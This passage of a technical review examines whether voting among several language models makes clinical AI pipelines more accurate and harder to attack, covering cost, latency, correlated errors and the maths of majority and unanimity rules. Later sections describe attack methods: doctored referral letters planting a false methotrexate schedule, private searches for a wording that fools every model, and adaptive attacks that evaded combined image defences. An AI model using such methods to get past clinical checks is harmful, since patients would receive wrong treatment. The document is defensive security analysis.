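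Some of Vivaldi's clearest gains take almost no compute. With a single prompt, the models' estimates of mean arterial pressure were off by about 10 to 12 mmHg on average. Vivaldi calculates it without error using a few lines of ordinary code. A hospital could add that code to a single-model system without adopting the rest of Vivaldi.

All these comparisons measured accuracy, and none included an attacker. They therefore don't show whether a seven-run vote that adds 0.0010 to a benchmark score is also harder to manipulate than a single run.

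### Waiting times in the clinic

Whether a delay matters depends on what the clinician is doing. A standard appointment with a British general practitioner lasts about ten minutes. MedGuards would take 7 seconds of that and the health-checkup assistant 19 seconds, and a doctor could talk to the patient during either delay. MedAgents, which took 70 to 113 seconds on exam questions, would take between a tenth and a fifth of the appointment, and Vivaldi with GPT-5.2 would take four fifths.

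These are averages, and a clinician also has to plan for the slow cases. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.15 seconds for their assistant. If the times are roughly normally distributed, about one answer in 40 takes longer than 29 seconds.

Time limits in emergency care are stricter. The Australasian Triage Scale calls for treatment immediately in the most urgent category, within 10 minutes in the second and within 30 minutes in the third. The 478 seconds measured with GPT-5.2 would leave about two minutes of the 10-minute limit, and the roughly 190 seconds Vivaldi took with Gemini 3 Pro would leave nearly seven. Both are too slow for a patient who needs immediate treatment.

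A better answer would also matter most for those patients. With a single prompt, the models recognised none of the cases in the most urgent category of the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale. With Vivaldi they recognised 30%, which is still too few for a department to rely on. The test also required at least 30 readings of each main group of vital signs, which a patient who has just arrived does not have. The results therefore apply more to monitoring patients already in the department than to triage on arrival.

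Treatment decisions can allow a little more time. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline recommends giving antibiotics ideally within an hour when septic shock is possible. Eight minutes of computing would take 13% of that hour, which also has to cover the examination, blood samples and preparation of the drug. The doctor could do this work while the pipeline runs, as long as nobody has to wait for its answer before giving the antibiotic.

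Overnight review has no comparable limit for a single case, and the number of cases matters more. In ten hours, one copy of the seven-run vote working in series could finish 21 MedChain cases. ClinicalAgents could finish 97, and MedGuards could check about 5,000 notes. A hospital can run more copies at once until it reaches its provider's usage limits. The vote takes about half an hour per case, which would be too slow for a consultation but fast enough for reviewing the previous day's discharge letters.

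### Cost at hospital volume

MedGuards costs about six times as much as a single call, but the added cost can still be small. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day would run 73,000 checks a year at one per patient. At the measured costs, checking each note with a single call would cost about $15 a year, and using MedGuards would cost about $96, or roughly $80 more.

Longer tasks cost more. If each patient's case were like one in MedChain, the annual bill would be about $3,000 for a single GPT-5.2 pass, $4,800 for ClinicalAgents and $21,600 for the seven-run vote. Vivaldi's 132,000 tokens per case would cost between $19,000 and $96,000 a year at Sonnet 5.5 prices, depending on how many are output tokens.

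Clinicians' time would still cost more than computing. At the earlier rate of $120 an hour, one extra minute per patient comes to $146,000 a year. But computing becomes expensive if the software runs on every note, order and test result. At 20 checks per patient, the seven-run vote would cost about $432,000 a year and a single pass about $59,000.

MEDLEY uses 30 or more models, and its compute and latency are harder to estimate. Abtahi and colleagues say only that its runs finished "within minutes", which may be fast enough for a case review but not for a prescription. They also propose a security monitor that checks disagreements among the models for signs of tampering. It would have to run on every case it protects, including the easy ones that a single model would have handled correctly. They acknowledge that they have not measured the overhead of this use.

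## The argument that an attacker must fool several components at once

The security argument for accepting this overhead is that an attacker who could fool one model now has to fool several. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, argue this for image classifiers: an attack on an ensemble, a group of models that decide together, has to fool more than one of its members. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where a second model checks what the first one reports seeing. They expect any defence of this kind to lower the odds of a successful attack but not rule one out.

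The argument has three premises:

1. The attacker can change the collective output only by fooling at least *k* of the *n* components.
2. One attempt fools each component with the same probability, *p*.
3. The components fail independently, so the odds of fooling one component stay the same whatever happens to the others.

An attack succeeds if it fools at least *k* of *n* independent components, each of which it fools with probability *p*. Its chance of success is always lower than *p* under a unanimity rule, where it must fool all *n*, but under a majority rule it is lower only if *p* is below one half.

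To "fool" a component here means to make it give the particular wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "daily" for methotrexate.

### The multiplication

Under unanimity, the attacker has to fool every component, so *p* is multiplied by itself once for each of them:

P(all *n* fail) = pⁿ

Under a majority rule with an odd number of components, the calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half fail:

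P(majority fails) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which *j* of the *n* components fail. The sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance that a biased coin lands heads on most tosses.

Suppose an attacker alters a referral letter so that each model has a one-in-five chance of wrongly writing "daily", so *p* is 0.2. If three models fail independently, exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The attack therefore fools at least two of the three models, and so wins a majority vote, with probability 0.104.

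| Models | Attack succeeds against a majority rule | Attack succeeds against unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.00032 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.000013 |

An attack that must fool a majority of five models succeeds less than a third as often as an attack on the single model. If it must fool all five, only about one letter in 3,100 works.

Multiplying the components' error rates to get the chance that they all fail requires the errors to be independent across the whole set, and independence within each pair isn't enough. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, describe a system in which separate programs check a web page's code, visible text and accessibility data before an AI agent may act. They multiply the programs' error rates on the assumption that each pair is independent. But if three checkers each fail 20% of the time, and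 the third always fails when the first two do, every pair can be independent while all three fail together 4% of the time, five times the 0.8% that multiplication gives. Zhang and colleagues warn that the product is too optimistic when an attacker controls several of the sources the checkers read.

The table also leaves out attacks that bypass the votes. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes ways to attack systems built on language models, including tampering with the software that coordinates the steps, and uses healthcare among its examples. If an attacker has a 1% chance of altering the program that counts the votes, the success rate against five models that must all agree rises from 0.032% to about 1.03%. Adding a sixth or seventh model would hardly change that figure.

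### Condorcet's jury theorem

The majority formula comes from a result about juries that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result for jurors who choose between two verdicts. Each juror has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and whether one juror is right is independent of whether the others are. A larger jury with an odd number of members is then more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

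*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) connects the theorem to ensemble learning, in which many mediocre models combine into an accurate one. The security argument uses the same mathematics but replaces "the juror is right" with "the attack doesn't fool the component".

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack fools a majority of models. If an attack fools each of *n* models independently with probability at most *p*, and *p* is below one half, it fools the majority with probability at most (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ. At *p* = 0.2 this limit is 0.8ⁿ, so it falls by a fifth with each extra model. The limit is loose for small groups, and for five models it is 0.33, while the exact probability is 0.058. Hsu and colleagues suggest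 that failures might be largely independent if the models are diverse enough, and also prove a weaker limit for models whose failures are correlated.

Under the theorem, adding models to a majority vote helps the attacker if the doctored letter fools each model more than half the time. If it fools each model 60% of the time, it fools a majority of three 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3% and a majority of seven 71.0%. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* gives the general result that when each member is right less than half the time, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows.

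Requiring a unanimous vote avoids this problem. At *p* = 0.6, the letter fools all five models only 7.8% of the time. But a hospital that uses a majority vote can't tell whether extra models make a given attack harder or easier unless it has measured *p*.

### What the attacker has to spend

If attempts are independent, the expected number needed to succeed is 1 divided by the probability of success. At *p* = 0.2, this is 5 attempts against one model and about 17 against a majority of five. The hospital pays for five times the compute to raise the expected number of attempts by a factor of about 3.5.

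This exchange rate depends heavily on how easy each model is to fool:

| Chance of fooling one model | Expected attempts, one model | Expected attempts, majority of five | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 863 | 43 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 117 | 12 times |
| 0.2 | 5 | 17 | 3.5 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 times |

Voting therefore adds the most protection when a single model is already hard to fool. It also increases the benefit of improving each model. Halving *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the attacker's effort against one model but raises it almost sevenfold against a majority vote of five.

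Larger groups add more attacker effort per unit of compute if the premises hold. At *p* = 0.2, seven models multiply the attacker's effort by 6.0 and nine multiply it by 10.2, so the effort increases by a larger factor than the hospital's compute only once there are nine models.

An expected 17 attempts is little obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ, where P is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After 20 attempts, this is about 0.99 against one model, 0.70 if the attacker must fool a majority of five, and 0.006 if the attacker must fool all five.

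Whether an attacker gets 20 fresh attempts depends on the setting. One patient has few referral letters, and the attacker may never see the pipeline's answers. Resending the same letter may also produce the same votes, which wouldn't count as a fresh attempt. But an attacker who sees the answers can learn from each failure and write a better letter, which raises *p*. An attacker who doesn't care which patient is affected can try once on each of many patients instead of retrying on one. Among 1,000 patients with one doctored letter each, a single model would give about 200 wrong answers and the majority of five about 58.

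Failed attempts against a pipeline can also leave a trace. At *p* = 0.2, 61% of attempts fool one or two of the five models, so the attack fails but the votes are split. An attacker would cause about ten splits, on average, before the first success. A hospital that logs disagreements might notice them if they are rare in normal use, but they were not rare in the Binghamton vote.

### The price of unanimity

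Unanimity looks far better than a majority vote in these figures, but they count only attacks. On a normal day, a unanimity rule also blocks a correct answer whenever one component wrongly objects to it. If each honest component does this at rate *f*, independently, the pipeline wrongly blocks a case with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With five models and a 5% rate of wrong objections, this is 22.6%, by the same arithmetic as for slow calls.

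The number of votes required sets the balance between the two risks:

| Votes required out of five | Attack succeeds (*p* = 0.2) | Correct answer blocked (*f* = 0.05) | Blocked per 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 2.3% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 22.6% | 45 |

Under a unanimity rule, an emergency department with 200 patients a day would have to resolve about 45 false alarms daily. At two minutes each, this would take a clinician an hour and a half, and someone who dismisses that many false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Requiring four votes looks like the better compromise here because it cuts the attack success rate to about a ninth of the rate under majority rule and blocks only four or five correct answers a day.

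*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) simulated this trade-off for software that must pass three automated checkers. When each checker was right half the time, requiring unanimity let through 1.6% of the bad work and refused 87.6% of the good work, close to the 87.5% the formula gives. A majority rule let through 6.1% of the bad work and refused 64.9% of the good work. The 64.9% is higher than a plain vote would produce because a checker in this system can also issue a "blocker" verdict that overrides the vote.

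Prifti and colleagues then replaced some of the five checkers with corrupt ones, while the honest checkers were 70% accurate. When the corrupt checkers approved everything, the unanimity rule let through 2.2% of bad work with three corrupt checkers, and the majority rule let through the same share with only two. But a single corrupt checker that issued blockers stopped all work under every voting rule.

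Human readers face the same choice of threshold. In the mammogram data behind *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, the average radiologist had a false positive rate of 33.6%. If five such radiologists erred independently and any one of them could recall a patient, they would recall 87% of the women without cancer. The researchers chose thresholds using half the mammograms and tested them on the other half. Tuning the threshold could improve the detection of cancers, the false positive rate or overall accuracy. A hospital could set a pipeline's threshold in the same way, but it could estimate only *f* from ordinary cases and would need attacks to estimate *p*.

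### Three meanings of independence

Calling the components "independent" can mean that they make unrelated errors on ordinary cases, that an input designed to fool one doesn't tend to fool the others, or that breaking into one doesn't make it easier to break into another. A pipeline can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own evidence, though people making the security argument often treat them as one property.

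Evaluators can test whether components make independent errors on ordinary cases by running them all on the same set of cases with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 10 cases. A count of 60 would refute independence. Independence is harder to test in larger groups. Five such models with independent errors would all be wrong on one case in 100,000, so a test with 1,000 cases can reveal a large departure from independence but can't confirm a rate that low.

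Voting can improve accuracy even when the components are not independent, so better accuracy alone does not show that an attacker would have to fool several components separately. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that a vote among three classifiers labeling speakers at city council meetings was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. All three ran on the same underlying model, and the paper acknowledges that they were not independent.

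Accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of accuracy on inputs that an attacker has chosen. Two models may miss different exam questions and still both be misled by the same false sentence in a referral letter. Juries have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret ballots stop jurors from influencing one another but do not make their votes independent, since a misleading witness can mislead them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this shared evidence breaks Condorcet's independence assumption in arguably every courtroom. Five models that read one patient's notes also share their evidence, so one false entry can mislead them all.

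One way to repair the argument is to calculate separately for each body of evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But each juror must then be right more than half the time on that particular evidence, and jurors who hear a convincing false witness probably won't be. An attacker looks for such evidence, which jurors would otherwise meet by bad luck, so the *p* that matters is the one for the attacker's best letter. That *p* may be above one half even if the average over all letters is 0.2.

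Kariyappa and Qureshi tested an ordinary ensemble of five image classifiers with the same design. It classified 85.1% of normal images correctly. The researchers used a separate set of models to build five attacks, the most effective of which reduced accuracy to 8.8%. Training the classifiers to have different weaknesses raised the lowest accuracy across the attacks to 35.0% for alterations of the same size.

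To support applying the argument to a clinical pipeline, testers would have to attack the whole pipeline, knowing its design, and record which components each attempt fooled. They couldn't tell from the overall success rate alone whether the components failed separately or together. Attacks aimed at all the models at once are the hardest case for the argument, because the attacker is searching for inputs that make the models fail together.

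Break-ins are independent if compromising one validator's computer or account does not change the chance of compromising another's, even if the validators tend to make the same mistakes. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) applies the binomial formula to such break-ins. If an attacker takes over each validator independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least *k* false approvals is no higher than the chance of taking over at least *k* validators. With five validators and a 5% chance of taking over each, the chance of at least three false approvals is no more than 0.12%. This bound holds only if nobody can forge an approval and honest validators never approve the false claim. It therefore does not cover a doctored letter that deceives honest validators, even if the hospital keeps their servers well separated.

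The evidence for this argument is a record of who controls each component, backed by security tests of whether an attacker can get from one to the next. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) gives each controlling party one vote, however many records it issues, because an attacker who takes over that party controls all of its records. By this rule, five models that a hospital runs under one administrator's password count as one component, even if five different companies trained them.

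## When models make the same mistakes

Engineers tested the independence assumption on ordinary software long before anyone applied it to language models. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification, every version runs on the same input, and a vote decides the output. The idea dates from 1978, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but interest has revived now that language models write code cheaply.

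### Separate programmers, shared faults

The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

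The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

Voting would still have helped. Averaged over all possible groups of three versions, at least two of the three fail on 37 inputs per million, about a nineteenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions failed independently, this would happen on only about one input per million, less than 1/600 of the single-version rate.

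The coincident failures came from mistakes that several students had made independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited numerical precision. More than one missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved students from both universities. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

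The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. They say N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently, but they do not claim that it fails.

### Why the teams need not meet

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how this can happen without any contact between programmers. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

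P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure rate. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match the prediction only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to models reading clinical cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and each model fails on 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each model fails on 80% of those. Suppose also that the models fail independently on any given case. Each model then fails on 20% of all cases, yet a majority of three fails on 18.5%, a majority of five on 18.9% and a majority of seven on 19.3%. Voting removes most of the failures on easy cases but adds failures on hard cases, where each model is wrong more than half the time.

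Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting does no worse on average than a single version if no input causes more than half of the versions programmers might write to fail. Even then, the benefit can be much smaller than it would be if versions failed independently. In one of their examples, versions fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A vote of five cuts the failure rate about 100-fold, while the formula that assumes independence predicts a cut of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs in practice, so they chose the distributions in their examples for illustration.

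### Shared errors among language models

Models can miss the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answer. Matching wrong answers are a greater danger to a majority vote, because different wrong answers split the vote.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

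Pairs of models from the same developer matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. The more accurate both models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided, even across different developers and architectures. Using different suppliers also doesn't guarantee different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

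Shared mistakes affect checkers as well as voters. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

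The best model is a high bar for the vote, because some committee members scored below 0.6. The vote beat the members' average accuracy of 0.746 by almost ten percentage points. But if 15 models of that average accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the votes alone did not show which one.

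Repeated answers from one model can appear independent and still add almost nothing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. On each question, a model's answers scattered around its own typical answer, and their deviations from it were almost uncorrelated from one answer to the next (correlations ran from −0.01 to 0.03).

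A model's typical answer was usually wrong, and averaging more copies could not correct it. Across all the questions, errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between two answers from different models. Averaging thirty copies of a model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had scattered around the truth.

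### Medical measurements

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) provides the most direct clinical measurement of shared errors. Twelve models judged whether each of 8,366 statements, adapted from MedMCQA questions, was true or false. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.55, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete dependence. It was about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families and 0.7 to 0.8 within a family.

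Turkmen and colleagues' best method for choosing a committee of five models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with about 16.9% for the best single model. The committee required five times as many calls and removed about one error in 28, even though they had fitted its combining rule to questions with known answers.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. A vote among 12 models scored 88.0%, and the best single model scored 88.3%. The best possible committee, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the answers, had four members and scored 89.4%.

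Strong models can seem to have different weaknesses because they make so few errors. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 5, 8 and 9 of 233 questions, respectively. The paper describes their error patterns as significantly different, but its *p*-values fit only if Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions ChatGPT missed. If the models' errors were independent, each would share only about 0.2 missed questions with ChatGPT on average.

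*LiveMedBench* (2026) also presents its results as evidence that models have separate weaknesses. It compares the 100 cases on which each model did worst and finds that two models share about 39 of them on average. Chance would produce that overlap in a set of about 260 cases. In a larger set, the same overlap suggests that some cases are hard for both models, though 61 of each model's worst cases are still not among the other's worst 100.

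Results vary more on whether medical models give the *same* wrong answer. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, whenever two or more models missed a question, they gave identical wrong answers, though this finding rests on only five questions. For example, every model that misidentified the smallest human chromosome named chromosome 22 instead of 21. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six models all missed the same 16 questions from Chinese medical exams, but their wrong answers differed on 13 of them.

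On one task in the clinical genetics benchmark *CGBench* (2025), all the models got the same 74.6% of the items wrong, but they tended to give different wrong answers. A pipeline that withholds an answer when there is no majority would stop many of these errors, while one that always releases the most common answer would pass them on to the clinician.

### How many votes a committee is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts correlation into a number of effective votes. If any two of *n* models have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces random error as much as averaging

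n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers would. For five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. However many models the hospital adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is two votes.

| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 5 models | 7 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

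By this measure, thirty copies of one model in the Fermi test were equivalent to 1.10 independent votes, and thirty answers as correlated as those from different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

The formula describes averages of numbers, so a hospital cannot get a failure rate by putting 1.67 into the majority formula. Calculating that rate requires a model of how failures coincide, and two simple ones are useful.

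The common-cause model treats failures as the earlier example treated slow calls: some hit every model at once, for instance because of an outdated fact in all the training data, and the rest are independent. If each model fails 20% of the time and 30% of those failures are shared, the common cause strikes in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. In the other 94%, each model fails independently with probability 0.14/0.94, or about 0.149. The chance that a majority fails is then

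0.06 + 0.94 × (chance that a majority fails independently at *p* = 0.149).

The first term does not contain *n*, so no number of extra models can reduce it.

The hidden-factor model, or Gaussian copula, allows for degrees of difficulty instead of an all-or-nothing cause. It gives model *j* a score on each case,

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ,

where *U* is how easy the case is for every model and ξⱼ is that model's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The model fails if its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the model's measured failure rate. This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation with a particular distribution of difficulty. With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.55, each model fails on 10% of cases of average difficulty, 44% of cases one standard deviation harder and 83% of cases two standard deviations harder.

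Turkmen and colleagues found that the hidden-factor model closely reproduced how many of their 12 models failed together on the MedMCQA statements. Their 0.55 is the correlation between the hidden scores. The correlation between the failures themselves is lower, about 0.33 at a 20% failure rate, so five such models would be worth about 2.2 independent votes.

### What more models buy

The table gives the chance that a majority of the models fail when each fails 20% of the time. The figures cover the worst case for a vote, in which the failing models all give the same wrong answer.

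| Models | Compute | Independent failures | 30% from a common cause | Hidden factor, ρ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 3× | 0.104 | 0.116 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 5× | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.154 |
| 7 | 7× | 0.033 | 0.071 | 0.147 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0.060 | 0.128 |

Compute rises in proportion to the number of models in every column, but the reduction in failures differs greatly. Using seven models cuts failures to a sixth if the models fail independently, to about a third with the common cause, and only to three quarters with the hidden factor.

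Price alone is a weak argument against the larger committee. Going from five models to seven takes 2,000 extra calls per 1,000 cases, which cost $18 at the earlier Sonnet price of $0.009 per call. Those calls prevent about 25 failures if the models are independent, 13 with the common cause and 6 with the hidden factor. Even in the last case, preventing one failure costs about $2.90, though more if failures were rarer. A hospital might gladly pay that to avoid a wrong methotrexate schedule. But adding more models of the same kind cannot bring the failure rate below the floor of 6% or 12.8%.

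Shared failures weaken a unanimity rule the most. Five independent models would all fail in 0.032% of cases. With the common cause, the figure is 6.0%, almost 190 times as high, and with the hidden factor it is about 3%. The hospital would still have all the false alarms that unanimity causes, but much less protection than it expected.

Reducing shared failures can help more than adding models. If the common cause accounted for 15% of failures instead of 30%, five models would fail on 6.9% of cases, slightly fewer than the seven models in the table.

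### Which differences are worth paying for

The easiest way to make the models differ is to use one from a different developer. Turkmen and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can help considerably. With *p* = 0.2, the hidden-factor floor is 16.6% at a correlation of 0.75, which is typical within a family, and 10.5% at 0.45, typical between families. The other evidence for using a different developer is weaker. In the Colombian test, the models that answered most alike were those of similar ability, and Claude Opus resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet. In the Fermi test, models from one family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Using a second developer is sensible because it may add nothing to the cost per call, but a hospital should not count it as a second independent vote.

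Buyers can also choose models that differ too much. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark of 21 models, the models whose errors least resembled those of the strong models were too inaccurate to improve a vote. Turkmen and colleagues found the same when they selected models mainly for being different. The third model this method chose was GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked eleventh of the 12 for accuracy, and the method's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%, higher than the best model's. Their more successful method chose strong models from four developers.

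Choosing models trained on different data should prevent more shared mistakes than choosing models from different developers, since a shared misconception may well come from shared text. But such models are harder to find, because commercial developers rarely publish full lists of their training data, and any two medical models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and journals. None of these studies varied the training data alone, so they don't measure how much different data helps.

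A different type of method has the clearest theoretical support. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to versions that programmers build by different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty of each input for methods A and B,

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

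Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative, so two methods can fail together as rarely as independent ones, or less often, if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other.

For the methotrexate question, the second method could be a short program that finds the drug and dose frequency in the answer and rejects "daily" for rheumatoid arthritis. Unlike the models, the program doesn't rely on learned associations. It can still fail, for example if someone entered the wrong rule or the answer uses wording it cannot parse, but a question that five language models get wrong is not especially likely to cause those faults. The program also takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to write and maintain a rule for each drug and condition it covers.

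Giving copies of one model different roles helps less. Telling one copy to act as a pharmacist and another as a rheumatologist changes what each looks for, which can help if the first answer overlooked something. But both copies learned the same facts and misconceptions. In the Fermi test, three rounds of debate reduced disagreement among copies by 93% but left their shared error essentially unchanged. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each copy its own instructions reduced the error, but the reduction was not statistically significant after Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for the number of comparisons. These were mostly small models making numerical estimates, so different clinical roles might help somewhat more.

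A hospital can check a proposed committee of models with the joint-failure count described earlier. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports such a measure for three-model votes, called the "synchronized failure rate", and recalculates it after replacing one of the models. It also repeats the test with no reference documents, with ordinary retrieved documents and with conflicting evidence. This is useful because models that give different answers from memory may fail together when they all read the same document.

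All these measurements come from ordinary cases, so they do not establish how often one attack would fool several models. Models that share many exam errors might still respond differently to the same doctored referral letter.

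## One input that fools several models

The calculations so far treat each doctored referral letter as a random draw with a fixed chance of fooling each model. But every component reads the same patient record or image, so an attacker can try many versions in private and send only one that fools enough models at once.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 plausible wordings of a false sentence about methotrexate to put in a letter, and each of five models misses 2,000 of them. If the models' errors are independent, about three wordings get past all five (10,000 × 0.2⁵), so a wording picked at random has a 0.03% chance of working. But an attacker with a copy of the pipeline could test the wordings one by one and find one that works after about 2,500 attempts on average. At the earlier price of $0.045 for five Sonnet calls, the search costs about $113, and the attacker can then try the same wording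 in other patients' letters.

If the models fail independently, an attacker can still search for a wording that fools several of them, but the search takes longer. If the models share weaknesses, more wordings work and the search is shorter. The attacker needs models to test on, and many clinical pipelines run on models that anyone can rent. The hospital's prompts and aggregation rule would be harder to copy.

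Let Fᵢ be the set of inputs that the attacker could plausibly submit and that make component *i* give the wrong answer the attacker wants. Against a unanimity rule, a joint attack needs an input that lies in all the sets, F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ. Against a *k*-of-*n* rule, an input that lies in any *k* of them is enough. The independence calculation estimates the size of the overlap, but the attacker needs only one input in it that a search can find with the time, money and attempts available.

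Transfer is the tendency of an input built to fool one model to fool another as well. Researchers measure it as the share of inputs built against model A that also fool model B. A high rate is bad for a pipeline, because an attack on one model then works on others with no extra effort. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because it only covers inputs built against A, and an attacker can also build inputs to fool both.

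### Combined defences against altered images

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and aims at all of it. Their test images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked three combined defences:

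- Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. It raises an alarm if the results differ too much.
- A group of 21 digit classifiers contains one generalist and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not fool them all at once.
- Three detectors from separate research groups examine the same image, and any one of them can raise an alarm. An altered image has to fool all three, as it would under a unanimity rule.

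In its designers' own tests, feature squeezing was 99.74% accurate at telling normal images from attacks made without knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attack evaded it on every image. The attack on the 21 classifiers also succeeded on every image, making the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree on a wrong digit that the researchers had picked at random.

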